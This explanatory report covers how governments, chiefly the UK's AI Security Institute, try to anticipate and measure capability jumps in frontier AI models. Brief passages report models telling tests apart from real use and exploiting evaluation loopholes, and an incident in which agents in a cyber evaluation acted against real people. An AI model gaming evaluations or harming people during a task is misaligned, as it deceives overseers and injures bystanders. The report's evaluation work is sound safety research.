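# Anticipating surprising capability jumps in frontier AI through evaluation

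## What are governments trying to prevent when they speak of AI surprise?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached at a given time. Frontier models have improved quickly but unevenly. Occasionally a new model shows a capability jump, meaning that it does something well that its predecessors did badly or not at all, and the gain is much larger than earlier progress would suggest. Governments worry most about jumps in abilities that can do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Several governments now employ scientists to test frontier models, partly so that a jump does not catch ministers unprepared. The UK set up the first government body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names are abbreviated as AISI.

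The founding document is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the department's Secretary of State, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She was referring to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and Americans found that they had misjudged a rival. Donelan attributed the surprise over ChatGPT to "rapid and unexpected progress in a technology of our own creation", rather than to a rival. She gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from further such advances.

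This is a slightly odd mission for a safety body, since a government can see a disaster coming and still suffer it. The department justified the mission by arguing that governments could respond effectively to AI only if they understood it better than they did in 2023. It hoped that evaluations, meaning structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, would "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". Early tests were to cover misuse (cybercrime, chemical and biological science, large-scale disinformation), harm to society, the strength of the safeguards companies build into their systems, and loss of human control. The department added that abilities relevant to loss of control "may emerge unexpectedly", and it wanted to track whether people could use AI systems to build even more powerful ones.

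### What a surprised government loses

A government surprised by a jump in AI capability mostly loses time. Software repair is the simplest example. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) describes two pilot projects in which frontier models helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. This work helps defenders only if they finish it before an attacker with a similar model finds the same weaknesses, so a model that is suddenly much better at finding them leaves defenders less time.

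Emergency services and public bodies need notice too. The same announcement described new planning for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Officials feared that a major incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for. They also expected to need expertise that the state does not yet have, and recruiting and training people with that expertise takes time.

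Law changes even more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, contrasts AI systems that improve from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example. It would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. In October 2026 ministers were considering whether to strengthen the Bill against AI-related risks. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, followed.

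On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reported Andy Burnham's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Parliament had still not passed the Bill. The government promised an amendment that would commit it only to reviewing whether government services should come under the new rules. Before a ministry that holds the records of millions of people could be held to the same standard as a water company, the government would have to complete the review, probably do more drafting, and give departments time to change their systems. That would take many months at best, so a warning that arrives with an attack comes too late for these changes to help.

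That day, Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of that rise may come from victims who have learned to recognise AI assistance or who report attacks more readily. Even so, a government would want to prepare for such a change months in advance.

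Preparation also depends on having people who can judge a warning. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, placed AISI in the tradition of the four inspectors whom Parliament appointed in 1833 to cover thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they had achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. Narayan said that everything else the government wants to do about AI "starts with understanding what we are in fact dealing with".

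False alarms also do harm, which people tend to overlook when they talk about "surprise". A government that acts on one spends money and political credit on the wrong problem, and may be stuck with a bad rule for years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for firm evidence leave society exposed in the meantime. An early warning system that raised an alarm every month would miss no jumps but would still be useless, so anyone judging such a system has to count its false alarms as well as its misses.

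### Where a warning could come from

How much notice a government can get depends on how companies build these models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, images and other data, gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its output. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs so far have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. The main phase of training lasts weeks or months, during which the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Further training then refines the model for particular uses.

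A trained model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make it act, engineers add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, keep notes and work through a plan. The model and scaffold together form an agent. This matters for early warning because a better scaffold, or more computing power when the model is used, can raise what a model achieves months after its training ended. A test result therefore describes a model in a particular set-up on a particular date.

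Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed, standardised sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In evaluations without fixed questions, experts may probe a model by hand for dangerous behaviour, or researchers may compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Attempts at prediction often use a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The time horizon is much shorter when the required probability is higher. In the software tests that Bengio and colleagues cite from 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

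AISI's best-known activity is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. If a company hands over a finished model some weeks before release, officials have only those weeks to respond to a jump, which is enough time to warn the operators of hospitals and power stations but far too little to pass a law. Tests on a checkpoint could provide a warning earlier, during training. A forecast made from weaker models, or from the trend in past scores, could provide one a year or more earlier, but would be wrong more often. Much of the difficulty in anticipating capability jumps comes from this tradeoff between early warning and certainty.

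### What AISI was not to do

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI a narrow role. AISI is not a regulator and does not determine government regulation. Its evaluations do not end in a pass or a fail, it does not designate any system as "safe", and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. The founding plan relied on a pledge by leading companies to give the government priority access to their models. Three years later, AISI had counterparts in ten other countries, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still has no legal power to compel companies to share their models.

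These limits are partly a weakness, since a warning changes nothing unless a company or another arm of government acts on it. But the refusal to certify models also follows from what tests can establish. A certificate of safety would require proof that a model lacks dangerous abilities, which is hard to get from tests. If a model breaks into a simulated network during a test, the tester knows it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of effort. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about dangerous tasks in general, where results depend so heavily on the prompt's wording and examples that testers struggle to prove a model incapable of anything.

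In 2023 the department conceded that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities. Its list of possible research projects included what it called the "evaluation-capability gap", the tendency of evaluators to underestimate the systems they test. So from the beginning, AISI could be surprised by a model it had already tested as well as by one that did not yet exist.

### From safety to security

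AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with £100 million in initial funding that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. Its researchers became the institute's first staff that November. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the new name reflected a sharper focus on threats to national security, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons made with AI's help.

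The mission statement changed as well. The AI Safety Institute's former government web page carried Donelan's sentence about minimising surprise. The AI Security Institute's current page gives the mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of surprise. AISI's own website likewise describes its purpose as informing governments so that they can keep the public safe. The work it lists there would also have suited the old mission, since it consists of testing leading systems before their public release and advising policymakers about emerging capabilities.

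The practical difference may be small, but the earlier promise to minimise surprise was easier to check. An outsider could, at least in principle, compare what AISI expected with what happened. It is much harder to tell whether a government has been "equipped with understanding".

### Hard to foresee, even for developers

Giving governments full access to what AI companies know would remove only some of the surprise. Companies hold unpublished information about their training data and internal tests, and they use models internally that are more capable than any on sale. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

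The difficulty is in predicting particular skills, since a model's overall performance is quite predictable. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that they have held while models grew about a million times larger. A developer who uses ten times the compute can say roughly how much better the model will do on broad technical measures. The formulas describe observed regularities that may not continue, and they do not predict which skills will come with the lower error. Individual abilities can still appear abruptly while the overall score climbs smoothly.

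The *International AI Safety Report* gives a simple example. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, whereas one might have expected gradual improvement with size. The improvement came from the prompt, so the developers had underestimated models they were already running.

Part of the explanation is that developers do not train models directly for the abilities people care about. A developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text while hoping for a helpful and accurate assistant, and these goals only partly overlap. It is then hard to tell what the model has learned by examining its internals, because that learning is spread over billions of weights and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Testing has become harder too. Bengio and colleagues found that it was more common than a year earlier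 for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them predictable. They also disagree about the general course of progress. The report sets out four scenarios for 2030, from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and treats all four as plausible. It synthesizes research published before December 2025 and contains no new experiment that would settle the matter. It carries weight because a broad group, whose members differ on how fast AI will improve and how severe the risks may become, still agreed on the sentence about developers.

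AISI's own directors wrote in similar terms on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) raised the possibility the department had wanted to track three years earlier. In the passages Burnham read to the committee, they told him that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". They also believed, with the same reservation, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

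The Prime Minister's Office was less guarded the next day, saying that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Taken literally, that would mean the 2023 mission had failed. But the office did not name a forecaster, date or test, so it is impossible to say how large the surprise was or who was surprised.

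## What counts as a surprise, and how can it be measured?

Surprise is the gap between what a specific person or group expected beforehand and what then happened, so the same test score can surprise a minister but not the engineer who predicted it. When the Prime Minister's Office said that models were advancing faster than anyone expected, it may have been right about ministers but wrong about the companies, whose staff work with models that outsiders have not seen.

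Measuring a surprise requires specifying whose expectation is meant and having a dated record of it, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. A forecast published with the result is weaker evidence than one published earlier. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports a rate of progress that it had estimated internally in February 2026 and adds that two newer models have substantially exceeded it. There is no reason to doubt the estimate, but outsiders have only AISI's word for what it expected in February.

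The expectation also has to be about a particular test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string of text to find, but "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. A forecaster who had predicted only the puzzle scores might not have been surprised.

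Even the model's name can be too vague, because it can refer to more than one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the public disagreement about the size of Mythos Preview's jump to people describing two different versions. An early checkpoint was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much better.

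### Four events that look alike

A sudden rise on a chart can come from a real, abrupt improvement in the model. To establish this, a tester has to give the older model the same tasks, with the same tools and effort, and find that it still fails.

An ability that seems new may have been there all along. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two examples from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. They discovered the benefit of step-by-step prompting only after the public had been using the model for several months. These surprises came from better elicitation, the work of drawing out a trained model's best performance, so better forecasts of the next model would not have prevented them.

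A flawed test can hide or exaggerate a jump in capability. In June 2026 Anthropic found a bug in a test in which models try to make a small language model train faster. The test had run on whichever type of processor was free, so the scores depended partly on the hardware. The published results showed a 30-fold speed-up for Claude Opus 4.6 and a 42-fold one for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of processor, the speed-ups were about 31-fold and 61-fold. The bug had hidden more than half of the difference between the two models. A scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can also make steady progress look abrupt, which is one of the main points in the dispute over emergent abilities.

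Finally, an ability can reach more users sooner than expected even if the best model has not improved. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded in spring 2026 and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, which suggests a leap in ability, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credit for using its models to search for such flaws. Epoch AI thinks older models might have found them too if someone had paid for the search. The increase in AI-assisted attacks that Burnham described to the parliamentary committee could likewise reflect either a better model or more criminals using an existing one.

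### Months ahead of trend

The most common way to measure a jump is to extend the past trend and calculate how much earlier the new result arrived than expected. The following example is illustrative, but its starting point and two main rates of progress come from AISI's work on cyber tasks.

A model has a time horizon of 16 minutes, and a forecaster believes that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The forecast for a later date is

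forecast = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

After seven months this gives 16 × 2^(7 ÷ 4.7), or about 45 minutes. Suppose that the best model at that point turns out to have a horizon of 180 minutes. This is four times the forecast, or two doublings, and two doublings at the old pace would have taken 9.4 months. In general,

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(observed ÷ forecast)

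If the forecaster had believed the doubling time was eight months, as AISI did in November 2025, the forecast would have been 29 minutes, and the same 180 minutes would have arrived about 21 months early.

| Assumed doubling time | Forecast after 7 months | Doublings ahead | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 29 minutes | 2.6 | 21 |
| 4.7 months | 45 minutes | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| 2 months | 181 minutes | 0 | 0 |

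*Illustrative figures for a measured horizon of 180 minutes.*

The choice of trend matters so much because a slower trend both lowers the forecast and makes each doubling equal to more months. The distance in doublings varies less, rising only from 2.0 to 2.6 when the assumed doubling time goes from 4.7 months to eight, so it is worth reporting alongside the distance in months. Someone who had expected the horizon to double every two months would not have been surprised by the result.

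The measured horizon is uncertain too. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI abilities, enlarged its set of software tasks by a third, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central figure. METR still called such ranges very wide. If the upper limit for the illustrative 180-minute horizon were also 2.3 times the central figure, the true horizon could be as long as 414 minutes, and the model could be about 15 months ahead rather than nine.

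Epoch AI applied this measure to 2026's cyber models using an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The index has risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, so the calculation is simpler and just divides a model's distance above the line by the usual monthly gain. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap considerably, but both lie entirely above zero, which is decent evidence that each model beat this trend.

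### Distance from a forecast that admits uncertainty

Being nine months ahead of trend would be remarkable if the trend had never missed by more than a few weeks, and ordinary if it often missed by a year. One remedy is to divide the error by the size of error that the forecaster had reason to expect:

z = (observed − forecast) ÷ standard deviation of the forecast error

A z of 2 means the result is two standard deviations above the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least that high is about one in 44.

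However, z depends on the scale. Suppose the forecaster in the example is typically wrong by one doubling in either direction. In doublings, 180 minutes is two standard deviations above the forecast of 45, which is unusual. In minutes, a typical miss lands at about 22 or 90, an average of 34 minutes from the forecast, so 180 minutes is four standard deviations above it and has a chance of about one in 30,000. Doublings suit time horizons better because past growth has been roughly exponential and errors tend to grow with the forecast. Percentage scores have a similar problem near their limits, since a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes only 2%.

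Surprisal avoids the need for a standard deviation. It comes from information theory and uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprise can be measured in bits. An outcome that the forecaster gave a 50% chance scores 1 bit, a 5% outcome 4.3 bits and a 1% outcome 6.6 bits. An outcome given no chance at all scores infinity, which is a good reason never to assign a probability of zero. Bits from successive forecasts can be added, so an institute could total them over a year.

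But surprisal also rises when a forecaster is uncertain. Someone who thinks eight outcomes are equally likely will score three bits whichever one occurs, though none would be a shock. It is therefore fairer to compare the score with the average score implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. The forecaster must also fix the outcomes in advance. Almost any forecast gives a tiny chance to a horizon between 180 and 181 minutes, so a horizon of at least 180 minutes is a more sensible outcome to use. In the example, its probability is 2.3% on the scale of doublings, or 5.5 bits.

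Coverage judges a whole record instead of a single result. A forecaster who gives 90% prediction intervals is claiming that nine outcomes in ten will fall inside them, and

coverage = outcomes inside the interval ÷ number of forecasts

If only 60% of results fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals over many forecasts, the forecaster has been overconfident. This measure, called coverage, needs many forecasts, and there are few frontier models. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 7% chance of missing three or more times in ten. Forecasters can also inflate coverage by using uselessly wide intervals, so the width has to appear next to the score. Coverage also counts every miss equally, although a government would care much more about a result far above the interval than about one just below it.

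### Discontinuities in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has applied a similar idea to technologies from sailing ships to superconductors. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity in years:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

The group's example is a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. This is the same calculation as months ahead of trend, provided that the trend line passes through the last data point. Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a catch-up after a long pause from counting as a jump.

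AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls one "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. This judgement is subjective, but leaving it out would be worse, because a point that misses a line through scattered data is no surprise.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten or more years of progress in 20 of them. It counted 88 such discontinuities in all, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case, at about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. They were not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence there is weak.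 Whether they count as a discontinuity can therefore depend on the metric.

These counts don't show how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They treat their figures as a loose upper bound. They found no jump of more than ten years in the two AI trends, which covered AlexNet, the image-recognition program that beat its rivals in 2012, and the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. But a ten-year threshold is far too coarse for frontier models. The illustrative model above is less than one year ahead of trend, as is Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, yet both would be large jumps for anyone with a few months to prepare.

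Ship sizes show most clearly that whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend chosen. If we assume linear or exponential growth, as is usual, the Royal Navy's largest warships show 11 discontinuities in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. All of them disappear if we instead fit a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, goes from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point about the world economy over 10,000 years. Growth follows a single hyperbolic curve, so the Industrial Revolution can be described as either a continuation of the trend or a sudden explosion.

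### Sudden gains across model sizes

All these measures follow progress through time. Researchers who study emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones without the smaller models' scores having foretold them, usually compare models of different sizes instead. BIG-bench, a benchmark of some 200 language tasks, came with two formulas for this purpose, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. One takes a family of models in order of size, notes the score of each, and calculates the step from each score to the next. Then

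linearity = R ÷ root mean square of the steps

breakthroughness = R ÷ root median square of the steps

R is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. The two measures differ only in that one uses the mean of the squared steps and the other uses the median. A single very large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median.

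If five models' scores rise from 0 to 80 in steps of 20, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If the scores are instead 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80, linearity falls to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 78.

Breakthroughness is good at picking out such curves from hundreds of tasks, but it is undefined when the median step is zero, as with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 80. It also uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so a jump between two models of nearly equal size counts the same as a jump between two that differ in size by a factor of a thousand. It doesn't account for expectations either. If a developer had forecast the score of 80 exactly, the breakthroughness would still be 78. The formula measures how abrupt a jump is, but how surprising an abrupt jump should be depends on whether it could have been predicted.

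### One jump or a faster pace?

A result far above trend can mean two quite different things for the future. Progress may have taken a single step up and then resumed its old pace, or the pace itself may have changed, which statisticians call a trend break. If the old trend was a + bt, where t is time, then after a change at time T the scores follow

score = a + bt + c + d(t − T)

Here c is the one-off jump and d is the change of slope. A single new model gives one equation with two unknowns, so any combination of c and d that puts the trend through the new point fits equally well, however precise the test.

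In the illustrative example, the horizon of 180 minutes could reflect a one-off gain of two doublings, or the horizon could have begun to double every two months. Seven months later, it would be 8.4 hours at the old pace and about 34 hours at the new one. The next model's result would normally show which explanation is right, but only if the test can distinguish between those two figures. The longest task in AISI's set of cyber tasks takes an expert 12 hours, well short of 34. AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an "isolated break" or part of a faster trend.

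Anthropic has followed the same question through several models using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic divided the index's recent slope by its earlier slope. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

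The next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, gave the first real evidence in June of whether the jump marked a lasting acceleration. It scored about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had. A lasting acceleration should have widened the gap, so Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upwards without becoming steeper. By September, with two more models on the chart, Anthropic was calling the jump a "one-time event".

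METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company, reopened the question in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on the same index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

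Part of the disagreement may come from how the trend is calculated. METR's period begins before Mythos Preview, and a single jump within a period makes the line drawn across it steeper. If an index rises by one point a month for a year and also jumps once by six points, a line from start to finish rises by 1.5 points a month, although the underlying pace never changed. But METR also saw data on unreleased models, and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 1.9 comes from the jump in April and how much from newer models they have not seen.

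A longer record can show both a jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trend lines on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit included a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. AI Impacts found a similar mixture in aviation, where an experimental jet, the Fairey Delta 2, was 19 years ahead of the airspeed trend in 1956 and the average yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

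Automatic methods can detect trend breaks but are prone to false alarms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fitted two joined lines to simulated scores, with the date of the break chosen automatically. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. In 38% of the simulations, on average, it also reported an acceleration that had not occurred. The method is suitable as a first alert that prompts people to look for other evidence, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

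Breaks during the training of one model raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) locates a breakthrough at the moment t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score being followed and Δ is a fixed number of training steps. In words, it finds where the gain just after a checkpoint most exceeds the gain just before it. Since the formula needs a score from after the break, it cannot give a warning in advance. It will also return some moment for almost any curve, including a nearly smooth one, so a researcher still has to decide whether the bend is large enough to matter.

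### Full marks and convenient trends

Every measure described so far becomes unreliable when a test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to separate them. Epoch AI found that many early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, so a large difference in ability looked small. Forecasters who rely on such a test will record little surprise even when models are improving rapidly.

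Time horizons can go wrong in the opposite direction. Once a model solves nearly every long task, the estimate of its horizon depends on a handful of failures, and very long horizons fit the data almost as well as moderate ones. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a result lies beyond a test's range, evaluators can honestly report only a minimum for how far ahead the model is.

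Choosing the trend after seeing the result is harder to detect. An analyst can usually find a starting date, a curve or a set of benchmarks that makes a new model look either shocking or routine. Even careful analysis can give different dates and sizes for the same acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration from April 2024 on its own index and a 40% acceleration from October 2024 on METR's time horizons. To avoid choosing a convenient trend, AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb that accepts a faster trend only at the third point, not after a single jump. The rule is sensible, but with frontier models the third point may arrive too late for a warning to be useful.

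A backtest offers some protection. The analyst makes forecasts from earlier dates, using only what was known then, and sees how often the method would have raised an alarm. Anthropic did this for its index to check whether every new model had looked like a trend break at the time. It was a good check, though the company introduced the measure in the same document that reported the jump, and it named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Epoch AI went further by choosing among its eight curves according to how well each predicted later data, judging them mainly on forecasts six months ahead.

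The number of tests also matters. An institute that follows 100 independent benchmarks with 95% intervals should expect about five results outside them each round, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If it announces only those results, every round will look full of surprises.

### Does any government have a number?

No government body appears to have published a numerical definition of surprise. In AISI's founding document, the UK government promised to minimise surprise but gave no unit for measuring it. In describing the 2026 results, AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" its earlier trends, but it gives no figure above which a result would count as a surprise.

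AISI also cautions that the exponential curve it fits to past results is not a prediction, which is fair because nobody knows whether the curve will continue. A model can therefore be far above AISI's trend without contradicting any expectation AISI has stated publicly.

The nearest thing to an official threshold is Anthropic's. As one test of whether its models have become dangerous in this respect, the company checks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. This is a threshold for risk, and Anthropic could cross it exactly when expected. Fixed thresholds also exclude results that fall just short of them. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024, just below the factor of 2 they had chosen to define an acceleration.

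A modest government definition would count a test result as a surprise if it exceeded a forecast interval. Before testing a new model, AISI could record a median forecast and a 90% interval for each main test. It could publish these forecasts with the results, or deposit them with an outside body if they were too sensitive to publish. Over several years, the share of results above the interval would show whether surprises were becoming rarer. AISI already has the tests and fitted trends it would need to make these forecasts.

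## How does the UK's AI Security Institute combine research with testing?

AISI has done both research and testing since its first months. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute and had two dozen researchers, it listed the two as separate core functions. It now has more than 100 technical staff. Although listed separately, the two functions depend on each other. Researchers look for what the tests fail to measure, and they often get their next question from odd test results.

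### Which models to test, and when

AISI's October 2024 blog post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is the fullest public account of its testing routine. At that time, AISI focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It used training compute as a proxy to identify these models before testing, because scaling laws suggest that a model trained with more compute will usually be more capable.

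AISI admitted that this rule could miss some dangerous systems. A small model trained only on biological data might use little compute and still be dangerous. AISI said it wanted a more robust way to identify systems that might bring "concerning capability jumps". It does not seem to have published one, but it has looked beyond the largest commercial models. Its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists two October 2026 studies of specialised biological AI, including one on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. It also lists tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

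AISI tests some models before release and some afterwards. The later tests show how a model performs in public use and provide a baseline for judging its successors. In *Early lessons*, AISI also described a more ambitious schedule, in which it would test a model again whenever the risk had probably risen. This could happen when a model overtakes the best existing one during training, when the developer gives a released model web search or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), or when outside researchers publish a better agent framework or a new way around safeguards. This schedule allows for abilities that people discover only after release, but it requires more cooperation from companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models at all.

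### Three tiers of testing

Thorough tests take weeks, and a company may be about to release the model. In 2024, AISI therefore ran quick tests first and used slower ones only where the quick ones produced "concerning or surprising findings".

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | The starting point |
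| 2. Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, close reading of successes and failures, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier models in a domain of concern |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks | A significant capability jump, or a concerning finding in Tier 2 |

If a new model did far better than its predecessors on automated chemistry questions, testers in Tier 2 would adapt their prompts and tools to the model and read its answers, partly to find out whether the gain was real. If it was, specialists would spend weeks in Tier 3 finding out what a malicious user could do with the model. A false alarm in Tier 1 adds only a week or two of testing, so AISI can make the first trigger quite sensitive.

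Running the tiers one after another can easily take more than a month. AISI tries to save time by doing as much as possible before it connects to the model, including designing and reviewing the experiments and drafting the report. It compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a study's methods before collecting data. The documents it prepares include the kinds of headline statement that testers expect to make, so adding a numerical forecast for each main test would take little extra work. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of the model, but it did not know how similar the two versions would have to be.

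AISI described the tiers as a pilot, a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so some models released since 2024 may not have gone through them. Its later publications describe similar methods without the tiers. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still distinguishes quick automated tests from slower probing by experts, but it does not make expert probing conditional on a surprising result. AISI uses expert probing both before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after tests on more than 30 models, lists six methods and notes that not all of them apply in every domain. AISI therefore now seems to use a mix of methods that varies by domain. It does not appear to have said publicly whether any formal triggers remain.

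In August 2026, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What each kind of test contributes

Question sets are the tests that take the fewest resources to run. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A language model marks the answers using criteria written by experts, and AISI checks its marking against that of human markers.

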